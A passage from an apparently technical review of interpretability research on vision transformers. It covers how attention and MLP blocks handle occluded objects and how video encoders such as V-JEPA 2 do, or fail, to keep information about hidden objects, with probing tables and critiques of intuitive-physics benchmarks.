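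The evidence is limited because the rankings come from only 27 usable pictures and the ablation again replaced values with zeros. The lists also mix attention and MLP connections, so the totals don't show which kind matters more. For objects that a patch covers completely, the paper gives two incompatible scores for restoring 500 numbers, about 13 per cent in one table and 54 per cent in another. The results for partly covered objects are more reliable.

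Juanico's paper also reports a misleading intervention. On clean pictures, Juanico raised every hidden value below −0.5 to −0.5. This changed the score by less than half a point at layer 34, but at layer 32 the score fell from 59 to 13 per cent, and only about a fifth of the answers still contained a readable box. Juanico had chosen the threshold for the final vector and warns that it can be destructive in the middle of the network. The drop is therefore poor evidence that layer 32 has a special role in locating objects.

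### Does attention transport and the MLP refine?

Only attention can move information between tokens in a transformer, but the architecture does not limit attention to that role. The common summary that attention transports information between tokens and MLP blocks refine it therefore follows only in part from the architecture.

A single head can compute something new. Let a coordinate c be +1 for brown fur and −1 for white. A head at token i divides its weight between token j, with a score of 2·c_i·c_j, and a neutral token, with a score of 0. The weight on token j is then

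e^(2·c_i·c_j) / (e^(2·c_i·c_j) + 1)

which is 0.88 if the colours match and 0.12 if they differ. If token j always contributes 1 to an empty coordinate and the neutral token contributes 0, the head writes 0.88 or 0.12 into token i. Token i now records whether the two patches have the same colour, which no weighted sum of the two colours could do. For fragments on either side of a slat, this is useful evidence about whether they belong to one dog, and no MLP block was needed to compute it.

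Experiments also provide evidence that attention corrects the content of tokens. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, examined a language model that receives a picture as 576 tokens. They fitted a linear probe at each layer to label every token as wall, ceiling, sky and so on, and chose pictures in which the probe mistook part of a ceiling for sky. In the unmodified model, many such errors disappeared in later layers. The errors lasted longer when the researchers blocked attention to all tokens with the correct label, and disappeared sooner when they blocked attention to the tokens with the wrong label.

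So the correction depends on information from other tokens, but the MLP blocks kept running and may have turned that information into a new label. Blocking some tokens also increases the weight on the others, because attention weights sum to one. Wu and colleagues show the effect on selected pictures, and their model is not a masked encoder.

The best support for MLP blocks as refiners is the radar experiment, where restoring a few neurons in the first MLP block repaired much of the damage from speckle. Odonnat and colleagues' probes are also consistent with this idea, since class information was easiest to read inside MLP blocks. But the radar result may not extend to occlusion, because speckle leaves evidence in every visible patch, and the probes don't show that MLP blocks improve the class information. PhiJEPA's MLP, built to refine predicted tokens, did not raise the segmentation score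 at test time.

Other results don't fit the summary well. The first MLP block in the supervised ViT-Base supplied a pattern of positions that was largely independent of the image, which is closer to adding a default than to refining what attention had delivered. In the rotary networks, attention built the spatial structure. *First Attentions Last* also gives reason to doubt that each MLP block works on what the preceding attention block has brought in. In ViT-Base, the inputs to neighbouring MLP blocks were very similar even though the attention outputs differed considerably. However, the similarity score was CKA, which can miss a small but important signal.

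Attention and MLP blocks also affect each other. An MLP block at a visible token can change the vector that later heads use to compute their attention weights. Removing that MLP block might then keep the dog's colour from reaching the covered position, which would look like a failure of refinement even though the failure was in transport. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could remove the MLP block while holding the later attention weights at their original values. If the colour then arrives, the block's role was to direct attention.

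## Objects hidden over time: evidence from video encoders

A network that completes a photograph of a half-hidden dog only has to fill in a plausible flank, and I-JEPA's predictor substantially raised classification scores by doing roughly that. Video allows a stricter test because the camera may have recorded the object before it was hidden. If a brown dog walks behind a wall, the next frames show only the wall, and they would look the same if the dog had been white or if there had been no dog. A network can correctly describe what is behind the wall only by keeping information about that dog from the earlier frames.

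Video encoders such as V-JEPA process all the frames of a clip together and have no separate memory for hidden objects. Information about an object that becomes hidden therefore has to pass through attention from the tokens of earlier frames to those of later ones.

Object permanence is the expectation that a hidden object still exists. Psychologists test it in infants by staging events that violate it. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to V-JEPA, using pairs of clips that match except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible clip.

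That test gives one answer per clip. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, instead examined what the predictor of V-JEPA 2 outputs for the hidden place at each moment. (The same two researchers ran the mask-shape experiments on I-JEPA.)

### Two worlds that differ only in the hidden region

Their basic experiment works like this:

1. Render a clip at 7.5 frames per second in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed.
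2. Make two versions. From a chosen frame on, the ball continues in one and is gone in the other. Outside the ball's path, the two are identical to the pixel.
3. Delete all tokens along the path from that frame on. Both versions now give the encoder exactly the same input.
4. Let the frozen predictor fill in the deleted tokens.
5. Encode both complete versions, and check which of them the prediction is closer to at the ball's expected position.

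Each token spans two frames, so there is a result every 0.27 seconds. The score is the share of 60 scenes in which the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. As a control, the researchers applied the same mask to clips that never contained a ball. They also scored a baseline that copies the encoder's tokens from the last visible moment.

| ViT-H, share of scenes judged "present" | At first | After 0.27 s | After 0.53 s | After 1.07 s |
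|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Moving ball, never drawn | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Moving ball, last view copied | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Stationary ball, never drawn | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Stationary ball, last view copied | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% |

The moving ball registered as present in 92 per cent of scenes at one step and in none at the next. The 92 per cent overstates what the predictor kept, because its output also leaned towards "present" in 30 per cent of scenes that never contained a ball. The smaller ViT-L and the larger ViT-g lost the moving ball about as fast and kept even less of the stationary one. From half a second on, the ViT-H predictor did worse than the baseline that freezes the last view, for both moving and stationary balls.

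The researchers also made the ball visible again in the last four frames, so the predictor had evidence from both sides of the gap. Only the step right next to the reappearance changed, from 0 to 15 per cent. The predictor seems to fill holes mainly from what is next to them in space and time.

In these clips, a mask hides the ball, so the predictor receives the location of the missing region, as in most of the still-image experiments.

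### The trace that remains

A choice between two versions can flip while the prediction barely moves. Xie and Alanwar therefore also report

e = (distance to "absent" − distance to "present") / distance between the two

If the two versions lie 10 units apart and the prediction is 12.0 units from "present" and 12.3 from "absent", e is (12.3 − 12.0)/10 = 0.03 and the ball counts as present. In the experiment, e fell from +0.014 to −0.030 as the score dropped from 92 to 0 per cent. At the same moment, e was −0.094 when no ball had ever appeared, so some information about the hidden ball remained.

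To measure how much, they projected the prediction onto the line between the two versions:

α = (z − a) · (p − a) / |p − a|²

Here z is the prediction, a the version without the ball and p the version with it, each averaged over the region. α is 0 when z equals a and 1 when z equals p. After half a second, α was 0.43 for the moving ball, 0.14 for the ball that was never drawn and 0.87 for the copied last view. With the never-drawn score subtracted from both, the predictor kept about 40 per cent of what copying would have kept. Clips in which the ball left the picture just as the mask began scored close to the never-drawn control, which means the trace reflects the hidden ball, not just the fact that a ball appeared earlier in the clip.

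The loss function could explain part of this pattern. V-JEPA 2 minimises absolute error, which favours the median of the possible outcomes. If the predictor's features implied a 40 per cent chance that the ball covers a token, the output with the lowest expected error would still be background. A "judged absent" result is therefore compatible with partial information about the ball. This explanation is weaker for a stationary ball, whose position is easier to predict, and the predictor also lost the stationary ball in about half of the scenes after one second.

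### A ball inside a closed box

In another version, an opaque box closes over the ball, stays still or moves, and opens after 0.5 to 2.9 seconds. The closed box occludes the ball, and no mask is used.

A linear probe on the encoder's tokens detects a visible ball with 100 per cent accuracy, even when the ball has a radius of only four pixels. In clips where the box stays shut, a probe on the box's own tokens still identifies whether the box contains a ball with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy for the whole 3.5 seconds tested. An occluder's tokens can evidently carry information about what it covers, as the example of the dog behind the fence requires. But attention may have spread the information that there was a ball to tokens everywhere, so the probe result alone doesn't show that the encoder places the ball inside the box.

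The predictor makes little use of this information. Its output was closer to "ball" than to "empty" in 5 per cent of scenes when a moving box opened after half a second, and in none when the box opened after two seconds. Xie and Alanwar also applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output, and the probe detected the ball in 2 per cent of scenes after half a second and in none later.

A new probe fitted on the predictor's output distinguished these scenes almost perfectly from scenes in which the box had always been empty. The output therefore carries some information from the earlier frames, but not in the feature that marks a ball in the encoder. Nguyen and Nguyen's filled-in features for still images also required a refitted probe.

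The encoder's success may not extend to natural occluders. In videos of real hands with an artificial coin pasted onto the open palm, a probe on the hand's tokens detected the coin with 75 to 89 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 56 and 59 per cent once the hand closed, so the information was mostly gone before the predictor could have used it.

### How masks and further training change the result

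In the basic experiment, the mask appears partway through the clip, and V-JEPA 2 was never trained on masks of that kind. To match its training more closely, Xie and Alanwar masked a block for the whole clip and showed the ball for 2.1 seconds before it rolled behind the mask. With the rest of the picture visible, ViT-H classified the ball as present in 52 per cent of scenes one step after it entered the block, and in at most 30 per cent at later steps.

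When they also hid a random 90 per cent of the tokens outside the block and the ball's approach, as much as in training, ViT-H kept the ball in 87 to 100 per cent of scenes for 1.1 seconds. The control started at 70 per cent, which makes the first step uninformative, but then dropped to 2 per cent. ViT-L and ViT-g did not improve. To explain the ViT-H result, Xie and Alanwar hypothesise that the predictor fills the hole from neighbouring tokens when many are visible, and uses earlier frames only when those neighbours are missing. The released ViT-H model can carry information about a hidden ball forward for about a second, but only under conditions that resemble training, not when most of the picture is visible, as in ordinary use.

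In the most telling intervention, the researchers trained only the predictor, for just 3,000 steps, on synthetic clips of balls entering boxes. The score for a ball hidden in a moving box for half a second rose from 5 to 100 per cent, and it stayed at 100 for hidden durations up to 2.9 seconds. Boxes that never held a ball scored 0. Since the encoder was frozen, its output must already have contained the information the predictor needed.

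The perfect score on the test clips is unsurprising, because the training clips came from the same renderer. With natural video as the background, the score was 85 to 97 per cent. The predictor had also learned something cruder than tracking. When the last frames of a clip showed that the ball had gone, it still predicted the ball in most scenes for well over a second of the gap. A predictor trained on natural video, with masks that start partway through the clip, did revise its output.

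After 16,000 more training steps with V-JEPA's usual masking, in which both the encoder and predictor learned, ViT-L retained information about a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but not about a stationary one. Adding masks that start partway through the clip had nearly the opposite effect, with the model mostly placing the ball where it was last visible. Feature prediction therefore doesn't in itself prevent a network from retaining information about hidden objects. It isn't known which difference from the original training produced these gains.

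VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels, retained almost no information about hidden objects. The large version reconstructed a ball with a radius of 32 pixels for 0.3 seconds, and the base versions did not do even that. With a plain ball, the test falsely indicated that VideoMAE had retained balls that were never in its input, in 73 to 100 per cent of scenes, because its normalised pixel targets make any flat patch easy to match. Using a chequered ball removed this artefact.

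Researchers can also build object permanence into a model. *iSEE* (2026) describes a model that gives each object its own vector, called a slot, and learns to follow hidden objects from where they reappear. On one benchmark, the model returned reappearing objects to their original slots after 86 per cent of occlusions, compared with 32 per cent for a similar model without this training.

### Why a high IntPhys score does not show permanence

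V-JEPA 2 does fairly well on IntPhys, a benchmark of paired possible and impossible clips, many of which hide an object behind a screen. With two frames of context, the released ViT-H model gave the impossible clip the higher error in 84.2 per cent of all pairs and 80.0 per cent of the object-permanence pairs. The same model loses a moving ball within 0.3 seconds. ViT-L and ViT-g lose it about as quickly, but they score 61.4 and 54.2 per cent.

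Xie and Alanwar then trained the ViT-H predictor on three kinds of synthetic scenes, all without the container masks, and compared the benchmark with their own test.

| Scenes used for 3,000 steps of training | IntPhys | Moving ball judged present after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 84.2% | 3% |
| Objects move | 94.3% | 88% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% |
| Objects jump to a random place in every frame | 88.7% | 58% |

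Training on scenes without motion raised the IntPhys score almost as much as training on moving objects, but helped far less with a moving ball. Even training on scenes where no object persists between frames raised the score by 4.5 points, so part of the gain probably comes from adapting to rendered images. None of the three predictors reliably kept a ball in a closed box. A model that did learn to keep a coin in a closed hand fell to about 29 per cent on IntPhys, well below chance. The three training sets ranked differently under another scoring rule, although the models trained on them all still beat the released model.

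A more basic weakness of prediction error as a measure of surprise is that it can be higher for a possible event than for an impossible one. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a sphere dropping towards either a solid platform or an opening. The sphere then either stopped at platform height, which is impossible over the opening, or fell past it, which is impossible at the platform. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error for stopping in both cases. A fixed error threshold, fitted on separate clips, classified 80.7 per cent of events correctly over the opening and 27.1 per cent at the platform. The test concerns solidity, not hidden objects, but any score based on the same error has the same problem. If the impossible clips in a benchmark happen to show the harder motion to predict, a model can score well without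 representing why they are impossible.

Most models performed at chance on *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder successor to the benchmark, while people were nearly perfect. Xie and Alanwar found that the released ViT-H model scored 53 to 54 per cent on it, and that training on boxes did not improve the score.

### Where physical information becomes readable

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, a larger successor to VideoMAE. One probe classified IntPhys clips as possible or impossible. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, its accuracy jumped from near 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent about a third of the way through the encoder, peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output. Accuracy followed the same pattern across layers for clips about object permanence as for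 the other clips.

Although these clips hide objects, the probe's input is an average over the whole clip, including any frames in which the object reappears changed or fails to reappear. The probe can therefore detect the violation from visible evidence, even if no token represented the object while it was hidden.

For finer measurements, Joseph and colleagues rendered a single ball that stays in view throughout. Its speed and acceleration were readable from the first layers, but its direction of motion became reliably readable only at one-third depth, between layers 7 and 8 of 24 in ViT-L. Direction information was split over many patches before that point, but afterwards a probe could read it from individual patches across the picture. Finding the direction in a token therefore doesn't show that the ball is at that token's position.

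The team also tested attention directly by blocking it between nearby tokens in the layers around the transition. The clip has eight time steps. R² is the share of variation in direction that the probe explains.

| Attention blocked within | Direction (R²) | IntPhys probe | ImageNet probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing blocked | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
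| 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| 3 patches and 1 time step, combined | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Motion and plausibility depend on attention in these layers far more than object class does. However, the "local" attention removed in the fourth row covers nearly the whole clip for a token in the middle. Blocking everything within three time steps leaves that token only one time step to attend to, apart from its own vector in the residual stream. There is also no equivalent experiment for MLP blocks. Joseph and colleagues found many MLP neurons tuned to particular directions, but changing only the ring-shaped pattern that these neurons form did not effectively change the direction that a probe read out.

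The fade towards the output is probably not why the predictor loses hidden balls, even though the predictor works from the encoder's final features. In the box experiment, the encoder's tokens still contained information about what was in the box, and a retrained predictor could use it.

Not every study finds the same curve. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) probed four depths with small nonlinear classifiers. On MVP, a set of closely matched video pairs, accuracy for V-JEPA 2 rose from about 52 per cent at a quarter of its depth to 86 per cent at the last layer, with no decline at the end. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) separated possible from impossible IntPhys clips in the small VideoMAE-base with 69.8 per cent accuracy at the first layer and 70.1 per cent at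 the best one, a difference too small for a sharp transition.

Alam also added the probe's direction to the tokens and reports that this changed the model's judgment only at layers 0 to 5. But Alam measured that judgment with the same probe at layer 5, where additions at later layers could not affect it, so the cut-off is a result of the experiment's design.

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* provides better evidence that later layers use motion information. The study used 400 synthetic clips with eight directions of motion. In ViT-L, a probe identified the direction of motion with 96 per cent accuracy at layer 4 and 100 per cent by layer 7, somewhat earlier than the transition that Joseph and colleagues describe. Removing the subspace that carries motion direction at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random latent directions. On real videos, the ratio was 5.3.

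That subspace takes up nearly 600 of the 1,024 dimensions, or 57 per cent. Removing so much could damage almost any information the encoder represents, so the ratio is only as reliable as the random controls, which the paper describes as matched. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), which connects V-JEPA features to a language model, gives a clearer comparison for speed. Removing the speed subspace lowered accuracy on new combinations of speeds from 98.9 to 65.7 per cent, while removing a random subspace with the same share of the signal lowered it only to 97.2. Both studies concern the motion of visible objects, and neither tests whether the encoder retains information about that motion once something covers the object.

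### Encoders trained in separate sections

The depth at which information becomes readable also depends on where training applies its loss. Normally, one loss at the end of the network adjusts all layers. In *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers*, Römer and Dickscheid (2026) split a 12-layer VideoMAE-type encoder into four or six sections, each with its own decoder and reconstruction loss. No training signal crossed the boundaries. Action categories became easier to read in early sections than in a normally trained encoder, while the last sections changed the representation very little. A transition at one-third depth in V-JEPA 2 may therefore reflect how the model was trained as much as what the task requires.

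Their occlusion test used drifting gratings, which are moving patterns of stripes. They blanked every patch except one, or two when the left and right halves showed different gratings, and computed

drop = (accuracy on full clips − accuracy on blanked clips) / accuracy on full clips

A fall from 80 to 60 per cent is a relative drop of 0.25. With a single grating, the encoders trained in sections had larger drops than the normal encoders did, starting from the second section. With two gratings, the pattern was inconsistent. The larger drops suggest that the encoders trained in sections rely less on any single patch and more on evidence combined across patches.

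Blanking resembles occlusion in that the encoder receives wrong content instead of none. But the patches were blank for the whole clip, so the encoder had no earlier view it could use. A grating also repeats the same stripes everywhere, so one patch can reveal most of the pattern. Blanking patches in real action videos made every model's accuracy so low that Römer and Dickscheid left the comparison out.
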